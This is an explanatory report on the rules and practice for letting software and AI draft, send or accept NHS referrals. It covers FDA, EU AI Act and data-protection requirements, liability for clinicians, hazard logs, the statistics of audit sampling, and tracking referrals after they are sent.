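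Suppose a service uses criteria like those in the NHS's example and accepts smokers aged 40 to 74 whose blood pressure is at least 140. (These limits are invented.) Age is simple to check, but a patient may have three blood pressure readings from the past year, two of them below 140, and may have stopped smoking last month. If the clinicians specified which reading to use and how to define a smoker, the software only applies their rules. If they didn't, whether the service accepts the patient could depend on which reading and definition the software uses.

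One test of a set of criteria is whether two clerks with no clinical training would always reach the same answer when applying them to the same record. NHS Lothian's RITA would fail this test, even with a high confidence threshold, because it predicts outcomes from patterns in past decisions that nobody wrote down as rules. RITA operates in Scotland, outside e-RS, but an English hospital using a similar system would probably have to show its predictions to a logged-in clinician.

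Rejections need more care than acceptances. If software rejects a patient with a reading of 138, it applies the rule correctly, but the GP may have referred him for a reason the criteria don't cover. The NHS's example covers only acceptance. A cautious service could let the software accept patients who meet the criteria and send all other referrals to a clinician.

Fixed criteria also can't correct false data. A bowel clinic's software could automatically accept men over 60 with a positive stool test unless they take a blood thinner that needs special planning. If our 62-year-old patient's form omitted his blood thinner, the software would accept him without the planning he needs.

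### The US test for decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but a 2016 statute excludes decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
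3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document, gives the agency's current interpretation. In one example, software assigns patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon, and a health professional reviews the recommendation and acts on it. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software like this, even though it gives a single recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The example excludes patients whose back pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment.

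FDA recommends that the supplier meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what data the software uses and how the developers built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. For our patient, it would need to show his haemoglobin, his stool test and the guideline they match, and state that his family history is not recorded. If the software invented "No family history of bowel cancer", the GP would be reviewing the output on a false basis.

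FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, since a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation properly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes "time-critical". In its examples, FDA treats software as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, or if it decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. An urgent bowel referral allows more time than either, so it probably isn't time-critical, but no example confirms this.

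The guidance does not mention automatic sending, but software that sends referrals itself seems to fail the third and fourth criteria, because it gives no clinician a recommendation to consider and nobody reviews the basis for a referral before it takes effect. The same program could fall outside device regulation when a GP approves each referral and become a device when it sends them on its own. Under the statute, classification depends on what the software is intended for, so a supplier that offers an automatic setting probably can't rely on some customers leaving it off. Opt-out sending is harder to classify, because the clinician can review the recommendation but the referral goes ahead even if she doesn't.

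Device status brings FDA oversight, which may require the supplier to obtain clearance or approval before selling the software, but it doesn't prohibit automatic sending. In 2018 the FDA authorised a product that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. A separate exclusion covers administrative support, so software that only transmits a referral after the GP has decided to make it may not be a device. The FDA can assess each function of a product separately, so filling in the form and deciding to send it could have different status.

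Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), makes a similar distinction for AI scribes. Products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A scribe that sent its own referral letters would not fit that description.

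### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse an output and stop the system. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomously the system works. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

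The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, except for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also doesn't require the overseers to be clinicians, although a service may need clinicians to judge whether a referral is wrong. Automatic sending could therefore comply if competent staff monitor the referrals and can cancel them. A service that checked referrals only after complaints would find it harder to show that anyone could notice a malfunction.

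In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. For AI in medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The earlier deadline was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. Device makers had questioned whether the high-risk rules covered their products, but a political agreement in May 2026 settled the question, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A device qualifies as high-risk under this route only if an outside body must assess it before sale, so some low-risk software is not covered.

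The other date, 2 December 2027, applies to stand-alone systems in fields that the Act lists. Some referral software may be covered, because the list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. If an EU health authority used a gatekeeping model like the one in Brazil, the supplier might have to meet this earlier date. Products already on the market may benefit from a grace period, whose scope the EU clarified at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

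Software that only applies rules written by people probably isn't AI under the Act's definition. A service that accepts patients using fixed rules on age and blood pressure could therefore fall outside Article 14, but it would still have to comply with data protection law.

### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions to this right are narrower when the decision uses health data. The patient must have given explicit consent, or a law must permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the service must also safeguard the patient's rights.

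EU regulators' guidelines list decisions about access to health services among those with a significant effect. Rejecting our patient's referral would almost certainly qualify, and putting it in the routine queue might too. It is less clear whether accepting it would, because he would get what his GP asked for. This is another reason to automate acceptances and leave rejections to clinicians.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It allows more automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. But Parliament kept a stricter rule for significant decisions based even partly on health data, which would include most referral decisions. These still need either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If they rely on public interest, the decision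 must also have a legal basis or be necessary for a contract with the patient.

NHS England advises asking patients for informed consent before using DERM, the skin cancer tool. This may not be enough, because a patient who agrees to have a mole photographed and assessed hasn't necessarily given explicit consent to an automated decision based on her health data.

Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in it. The Act only partly defines "meaningful". Organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics), and ministers can make regulations on what counts. Under the more specific EU guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and do more than make a token gesture.

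The table applies these ideas to referrals. It is an interpretation, and a court could disagree.

| Arrangement | Is a person meaningfully involved? |
|---|---|
| Form awaiting approval | Yes, if the clinician considers the case and can change the form |
| Opt-out sending | Only if the clinician opened the notice and considered it |
| Automatic sending with review afterwards | Not in the original decision, though the review may provide a safeguard |
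| Automatic sending without routine review | No |
| Automatic acceptance by fixed criteria | Probably not, since clinicians approved the criteria but did not consider the patient |

Approval can also fail the test of meaningful involvement. Suppose a GP has ten minutes to approve 40 forms, or 15 seconds each. She has the competence and authority to change our patient's form, but 15 seconds isn't long enough to find the hospital letter recording his switch from warfarin to apixaban. If her click doesn't count as meaningful involvement, the practice has been making solely automated decisions without knowing it, and probably without the required safeguards. Spending five minutes on each form would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes.

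Having a person approve software's output may not stop it from counting as an automated decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer credit. A hospital that almost always follows its software's urgency ratings might be in a similar position, even if staff formally confirm each one. British courts don't have to follow the judgment, but they may take it into account.

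### Who takes the blame

The GP with 15 seconds per form might also be held responsible for the errors she misses. Jia and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", a frontline worker who bears all the liability for harm that an AI system did much to cause. They worry that clinicians often don't understand how the software reached its output well enough to evaluate it, though they don't object to clinicians being liable in general. Lack of time makes this worse. If our patient's colonoscopy goes wrong because the form listed warfarin, the GP's approval is easy to show, but a flaw in the software's design may be much harder to prove.

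Jia and colleagues argue that letting software handle some cases alone would protect clinicians, because nobody could blame a GP for a referral she never saw. They admit that the liability might move to clinicians who audit the software for its manufacturer. Two of the researchers own shares in Histofy, an AI pathology company, so they may profit from wider automation.

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so an injured patient must claim against a person or an organisation. In English general practice, a state-backed scheme has covered negligence claims over NHS work since 2019. A GP is therefore unlikely to pay compensation personally, but could still face a complaint or an investigation by their professional regulator.

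The opposing argument is that a named approver protects patients. She can stop a bad referral and has a personal reason to read each one carefully. If something goes wrong, the patient knows whom to ask. Without her, the practice, the hospital and the supplier could each blame the others. This view has public support. A national commission on AI in healthcare gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that their support for AI depended on meaningful human oversight, among other conditions. Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the commission's deputy chair, says patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, and want clear accountability when things go wrong.

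The two sides disagree partly about whether responsibility makes people check better. If it does, naming the GP helps patients even if it is hard on her. But a GP who is held responsible still has only 15 seconds per form and still can't see a letter the software left out. The simulations of AI-drafted replies don't resolve this, because the physicians who missed errors faced no consequences. The argument for a named approver is therefore strongest where she has enough time, can see the sources and is free to refuse, because without any of these her approval does little to protect the patient, even though it gives the patient someone to blame.

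The NHS's senior responsible person can also provide accountability. This person answers for the whole automated process, so the patient still has a named person to hold responsible, and is better placed than a GP to have the criteria changed or the software switched off. But the role may go to a manager who can't judge the clinical risks, and who could become a liability sink too if they have to accept those risks without good advice.

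### The UK's proposals of 2026

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent group that advises the MHRA, published its recommendations in September 2026. They are not yet rules, and the government has promised to respond separately.

The commission favours sharing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN reports that the commission wants contracts to specify which risk controls the manufacturer and the provider must each supply, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden once a product is in use. A contract for referral software could, for example, require the supplier to report known extraction errors and the practice to set aside enough time for review. The commission also wants patients to have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

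Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, welcomed the commission's recognition of the liability-sink problem. But its deputy medical director was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Unless that law changes, a contract might help a practice recover money from a supplier but wouldn't necessarily make it easier for a patient to claim against the supplier directly.

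The commission also recommends *staged authorisation*, under which a new AI model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. Referral software could start with prior review and move to automatic sending for some cases if the results were good enough. Hospitals that use DERM already make a similar transition, but NHS England lets them decide when they have enough local confidence. A regulator could instead decide what evidence every hospital needs. The MHRA's announcement doesn't specify what that evidence would be, or whether full authorisation would allow software to act without a clinician's approval.

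The commission also proposes updating the definition of a medical device and reviewing products that manufacturers themselves place in the lowest risk class. Both changes could affect referral software, because a supplier may regard its product as an administrative tool even when it influences how soon a patient is seen.

An evaluation due to finish in January 2027 may also affect the rules for GP practices. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to evaluate AI that sorts patients' requests when they first contact the NHS. According to the paper, people still review the final decisions in such systems, although policymakers and developers are discussing fully automated triage. The evaluation should produce a framework for monitoring these tools.

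## Recording and auditing the choice

A service that lets software send or accept referrals needs a log of what happened to each referral and a record of why the organisation chose its arrangement, for example why it lets software accept some patients before a clinician has read their letters. An auditor can find faulty referrals in the log, but she needs the record of reasons to know how many the organisation had been prepared to accept. With both, she can check whether those reasons turned out to be sound.

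### The log of each referral

NHS England's *NHS e-Referral Service FHIR API*, a guide for suppliers whose software connects to e-RS, requires them to keep an audit log and suggests what to put in it:

- an identifier that e-RS returns for each transaction, so that investigators can match the supplier's log with the e-RS log
- a second identifier, created by the supplier's software, for tracing the request through both systems
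- the date and time
- the booking reference number of the referral
- the patient's NHS number
- the end user, and anyone on whose behalf that user acted.

The log helps the organisation investigate incidents and tell patients, on request, who has seen their data. The list only gives examples, and suppliers must decide what else their software needs to record.

When software writes to e-RS unattended, the NHS requires the log to describe the action as an automated system response and to give the system's ID and the senior responsible person, who may never have heard of the patient. NHS England's guide says this person is not the "end user" whom suppliers should record, but it dates from July 2024, when unattended access was still read-only. With read-only access, the log could name a member of staff who later looked at the data the software had fetched. An automatic acceptance may have no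 such person, so "none" is probably the most accurate entry for the end user, because a name would suggest that somebody had considered the referral.

These fields identify the message, but an auditor also needs to know how the software and the clinician produced its contents. The table lists what else to record, using our 62-year-old patient's referral as the example.

| Also record | What an auditor could find out |
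|---|---|
| Version of the software and its settings | Which other referrals might have the same fault |
| Documents and data the software read | Whether it never opened the hospital letter about apixaban, or opened it and missed the change |
| Original draft | Whether the software or the GP entered warfarin |
| Each edit and its author | Whether anyone corrected the "No" for weight loss |
| Time the draft was open | Whether the GP had long enough to read it |
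| Result of each automation criterion | Why the software sent this referral without approval |
| Receipt, triage decision and appointment | Whether the clinic received the referral and acted on it |
| Outcome | What the specialist found, and whether the errors mattered |

The software should save the original draft before anyone edits it. If it keeps only the final version, nobody can calculate the catch rate, because a corrected referral looks the same as one that never had an error. The software should also record which version of each document it read. An auditor who opens our patient's record six months later will see letters that arrived after the referral, and might blame the software for missing a fact that hadn't been added yet.

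A long gap between opening a form and approving it is weak evidence that the GP checked it, since she may have been interrupted. But if she approved a two-page form after four seconds, she can't have compared it with the record.

A log this detailed is a sensitive medical record. Storing references to documents instead of copies would reduce duplication, but it only works if the originals stay available for as long as auditors need them. NHS England leaves the retention period to data protection law and each organisation's policy. A service that deletes its logs after a year may be unable to investigate a cancer diagnosed in the second year.

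### Hazard logs and safety cases

In England, two clinical safety standards already require much of the second record. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to have a process for managing clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a *clinical safety officer*. DCB0160 requires health organisations that use the software to assess and manage its risks in their own setting.

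The *hazard log* and the *safety case* are the two most important documents here. The hazard log lists a system's known clinical risks, the controls that reduce them and who accepted the remaining risk. The safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' hazard logs to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps so that readers can trace every update.

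Suppose a supplier's log includes the hazard "referral lists a medicine the patient no longer takes". The harm is that the clinic plans a procedure around the wrong blood thinner, and the control is "GP reviews the draft before sending". The supplier rates the risk as acceptable with that control in place. If a practice switches to automatic sending, it removes the control. The rating then no longer applies to this hazard or any other that relies on the GP's review, and the practice has to reassess them all.

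The same entry can understate the risk even when the GP reviews every draft. If the log lists review as a control without a catch rate, the entry looks the same whether the GP finds 90% of errors or 18%. Adding the measured rate would show how much review reduces the risk.

A practice also can't rely on a supplier's safety case alone, because its scope is limited. The NHS's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, which covers guidance on connecting decision support software, excludes the software that suppliers build from the guidance and the deployment of that software. Under DCB0160 the practice needs its own assessment, which it should reopen if the arrangement changes. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023), for instance, applies the standard when the trust deploys, uses,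 modifies or retires a system.

Practices starting a hazard log can borrow from the *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which covers the risks of England's standard for the information in a referral. They would have to add the hazards that come from their own choice of who checks that information.

Health organisations currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on software suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these powers. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 named AI and monitoring after deployment among the gaps in the standards, and thought compliance checks were insufficient. The review's public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, so the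 revised text is still to come.

HSSIB investigates patient safety in England's health services. It recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects those services, check for continuing compliance with DCB0160 when it assesses hospital prescribing software. HSSIB did not make a similar recommendation for referral software alongside this one.

### Publishing the reasons

Hazard logs are mainly for safety staff, and patients rarely see them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) provides a template for telling the public about software that significantly influences decisions affecting them. It is mandatory for central government departments, and the government encourages the wider public sector, including NHS hospitals, to use it. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

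The template covers much of what a patient might want to know, including the previous process, the alternatives considered, how people review decisions, how to appeal, how well the model performs and what the risks are. But an organisation could complete every field without explaining why it chose its form of review. In the government's invented example, a council uses software to allocate school places, and staff check the allocations and can override them before the council announces them. Under "alternatives considered", the council explains why it gave up its old spreadsheets and mentions other technical options, but it doesn't explain why it kept the staff check or what evidence would persuade it to drop the check. The example does include two useful measures, the number of decisions that staff overrode and the number of successful appeals.

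In its non-binding 2019 ethics guidelines, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked organisations to document their reasons for any trade-off between conflicting aims, such as speed and accuracy. It also said that whoever made the decision should remain accountable for it and keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate.

In its guidance on DERM, the skin cancer tool, NICE gives its reason for one part of the decision, keeping clinician review for people with black or brown skin. A hospital that drops review for other patients would need to add its own reasons. NHS Lothian could have published the results of the parallel run that persuaded it to begin RITA's live trial.

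### A sample decision record

The record below is for an invented hospital clinic that treats high blood pressure. The clinic receives 6,000 referrals a year and wants software to accept the simplest 3,600. The record should fit on two pages. Attached to it should be the hazard log and the approvals that the NHS requires for software to act unattended.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 1 December 2026, software accepts referrals that meet the automation criteria. A clinician triages all others. The software never rejects a referral. |
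| Options compared | (a) A clinician triages every referral, as now. (b) Software accepts some, and clinicians audit 50 of those a month. (c) Software accepts some, and nobody audits them. The clinic chose (b). It rejected (c) because a rise in errors could go unnoticed. |
| Automation criteria | Age 40 to 74. Last two coded systolic readings both between 140 and 179 and less than 90 days old. Not pregnant. Comments box empty. |
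| Measured time | Triage takes 3 minutes per referral, so automating 3,600 saves 180 hours a year. Auditing 600 at 6 minutes each takes 60 hours. |
| Measured errors | In a parallel run, 720 referrals met the criteria. Two consultants judged that 4 of these patients (0.56%) needed a different clinic or a faster appointment. In a separate test, clinicians caught 20 of 50 planted errors. |
| Accepted residual error rate | 1.5% of automatically accepted referrals |
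| Objections | One consultant thinks the parallel run was too small to reveal rare, severe errors. |
| Owner | The clinic's clinical director, by name |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, and before any software update |
| Conditions for restoring prior review | Three or more consequential errors in two months of audits (100 cases). Any error that contributes to serious harm. Any update that the clinic has not tested. Any month without an audit. |

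Someone outside the clinic can use these figures to check the decision. At a rate of 0.56%, the software would wrongly accept about 20 patients a year. Clinicians who catch 40% of errors would have stopped eight of those, so automatic sending saves a net 120 hours but lets through eight more errors, which is 15 hours saved per additional error. Under the break-even rule, automatic sending makes sense only if such an error usually does less harm than clinicians can prevent with 15 hours of their time. The clinic can repeat the calculation if it measures a different catch rate in its next test.

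The accepted error rate is higher than the measured one because the measurement is uncertain. With 4 errors in 720 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. The parallel run could not have shown that the software met a stricter limit of 0.6%.

The condition for restoring review needs a numerical threshold, or staff will argue about whether errors have become frequent enough. One option is three or more errors in 100 cases audited over two months. If the true error rate is 0.56%, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so false alarms should be rare. If the rate rose to 3%, the audit would have about a 58% chance of meeting the threshold in any two-month period, so the clinic might need four months or more to notice. A larger monthly audit would detect the rise sooner but take more hours.

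Recording the consultant's objection takes only one line. If a rare, severe error occurs, the clinic can then see that somebody had predicted it, and the director will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

### Auditing referrals after they go

An audit estimates the residual error rate by comparing a random sample of referrals with the patients' records. A clean sample doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* referrals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. For small rates, this works out at

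*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sample of 600 clean referrals therefore supports an error rate below about 0.5%. Lijo's figure of 352 clean checks for a rate of 0.85% follows the same rule.

Finding a few errors raises the bound, as this table for a sample of 600 shows.

| Errors found in 600 | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% |
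| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.29% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 1.75% |

The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error, but auditors are clinicians and can miss some too. If they notice a share *d* of the errors, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *d*). Auditors who notice only half would need to find no errors in 1,200 referrals to support the same 0.5% bound. More time per case than ordinary reviewers have, access to the sources, and a second auditor who works independently should each help. A service can also plant errors in the audit sample to measure how many its auditors find.

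Patients can still be harmed even if the bound is reliable. With 10,000 referrals a year, an error rate just below 0.5% still allows nearly 50 faulty ones, and the bound does not measure how serious they are. It can also hide a much higher error rate in one group of patients. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 patients had most of their history in scanned letters. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 of them. If all 30 referrals were free of errors, the service could conclude only that the error rate for that group is below about 10%. It would need a separate, larger sample of those patients to set a tighter bound.

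A small practice that sends 50 automatic referrals a month would need a year to audit 600, even if it checked every one, and the supplier might have updated the software several times by then. Practices that use the same version and settings could pool their audits. They should still compare results between practices, because one with untidy records may have more errors than its neighbours.

Incident reports and complaints are cheaper than audits, but they can't replace a random sample. Many errors go unnoticed, and staff don't report all the others. In its August 2026 recommendations on advice requests, HSSIB listed gaps in general practice's reporting of safety incidents among the risks that need evaluation. A practice with no reported errors may just be poor at reporting them. Reports can still reveal kinds of error that the auditors had not thought to look for. A service can then audit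 extra cases of that kind, as long as it excludes them when estimating the overall error rate.

### Patients with no referral to audit

To find missed referrals, auditors must also sample patients for whom the software recommended nothing. Random sampling works poorly here because most of these patients don't need a referral. If the software recommended nothing for 20,000 patients and 40 of them should have been referred, a random sample of 600 would have a 30% chance of including none of the 40. Finding none would still be compatible with up to 100 missed referrals, or 0.5% of the 20,000 patients.

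Checking where missed referrals are likely is more efficient. The practice could take every positive stool test from the past three months and check whether a referral followed. It should get the list from the laboratory, because a search of its own coded data would miss the scanned result for the same reason the software did. When a hospital diagnoses bowel cancer in a patient who arrived as an emergency, the practice can also look back for an earlier result that should have prompted a referral. This finds the cases that matter most, but only after the harm has happened.

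Random samples are still useful because targeted searches find only the kinds of omission that somebody has thought of. A practice could read 50 random records a year to look for others, without expecting a precise rate of omissions.

For incoming referrals, the equivalent check is to sample the ones that the software rejected or put in the routine queue.

### Testing after an update

An audit applies only to the software version that produced the referrals. A new language model may correct old errors and introduce others, and a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can replace it without the practice doing anything. The contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the practice of every change.

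Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* quotes a 2024 letter in which Baroness Merron, the minister for patient safety, wrote that organisations must manage clinical risk throughout a record system's life, "including version upgrades". But an HSSIB investigation of electronic record systems found that organisations did not always keep them up to date with national standards or with changes to their own care processes. The second failure is easy to overlook because a referral form can become wrong even if the software stays the same. For example, if a bowel clinic starts to ask for the stool test in different units, the old mapping may put the wrong number in the new field.

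Repeating a 600-case audit after every update would take clinicians a lot of time. A faster method is to run the old and new versions on the same 600 recent patients and compare the outputs. If 570 forms are identical, the earlier audit still applies to those, and clinicians need to read only the 30 that differ. Language models can produce different text from the same record each time, so the service should first run the old version twice to see how much its output normally varies.

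A fixed set of test patients is also worth keeping. It might include our patient's record, which has an outdated medicine list, weight loss mentioned in a free-text note and no family history. A version that fails a test the previous version passed shouldn't send referrals without clinician review. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, particularly if the supplier knows the test cases and has adjusted the software to them.

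### What happens after a request is sent

A correct referral can still fail if nobody acts on it. HSSIB's interim report *Electronic patient record systems* (August 2026) examined "advice and guidance", in which GPs electronically ask a specialist for advice before or instead of referring a patient. The report is not about AI, so it is indirect evidence, but automated referrals depend on the same kind of electronic path.

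HSSIB's *Rapid evaluation of NHS advice and guidance services needed to protect patients* (2026) reports strong support for these services where they work well, but also evidence that poorly designed or monitored ones had contributed to physical and psychological harm, including delayed and missed diagnoses. Problems with the NHS e-Referral Service (e-RS) made patients harder to track. Some local services required GPs to ask for advice when they wanted to refer, and some declined referrals even though the GP was still concerned. There was little data on safety outcomes, so the report can't show how common the harm is.

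According to Wilkinson's *Pause to A&G expansion urged over patient safety concerns* (2026), one case that HSSIB cited concerned a patient with epilepsy. The coroner's report, Persaud's *Andrew Ewin-Ripp* (2024), records that on 9 August 2022, after the 27-year-old had reported four seizures that year, his GP sent an advice request to a neurology team that didn't know him. Nobody had answered by 4 September, so the GP sent an urgent request that day to the team that had treated him before. That team had still not triaged it 58 days later, on 1 November, when he had a seizure at home. He died on 4 November. The coroner recorded a natural death and found no evidence that his care had contributed to it, but she was concerned that similar failings could lead to other deaths.

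A log that stopped at sending would show both requests as successful. Someone had to notice the missing reply to detect the delay. The GP noticed after the first request, presumably because they had written it and were expecting an answer. Under automatic sending, the GP may not know that a referral exists, in which case nobody would be waiting for the reply.

Software that sends referrals unread therefore needs to track each referral after sending it. It could set a deadline for each step and alert a named member of staff if the step isn't completed in time. For our patient, the software might check within one working day that the letter was attached, within two that the clinic had opened the referral, and within a week that he had an appointment. Only the first of these limits comes from NHS advice. A technical acknowledgement from e-RS is not enough for the second check, because it confirms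 that a computer accepted the message, not that the right team has seen it. An auditor can test the whole path by phoning the clinic about a random sample of referrals and asking what stage each patient has reached.

Many practices already do some of this by hand. The King's Fund, a health think tank, pointed out in response to the HSSIB report that GPs spend significant time on manual workarounds because they can't rely on the electronic system. If automation increases the number of referrals, staff who keep a spreadsheet of unanswered requests will have more to chase, and any calculation of time saved should account for their time.

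Hospitals' letters to GPs have a similar weakness. *Hospital failures to send patient documents to GPs harmed patients* refers to Pulse's own investigation into hospitals that failed to send more than 700,000 documents. HSSIB's report on discharge from hospital found that organisations don't always oversee a document from its creation through sending and receipt to the action that follows. A missing discharge letter can also cause errors in a later referral. If the letter about our patient's apixaban had never arrived, neither the software nor a careful GP could have found the change in his record.

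HSSIB asked NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care to evaluate advice and guidance rapidly and to address the findings before expanding it further. It wanted the evaluation to cover how well local services identify and reduce the risks of using e-RS, in line with the safety standards. In their response, dated October 2026, the two bodies said they expected interim results by December 2026 and final conclusions by summer 2027. They also promised to consider improvements to e-RS but gave no date. A service that starts automatic sending before any such improvements will have to build its own way of tracking requests.
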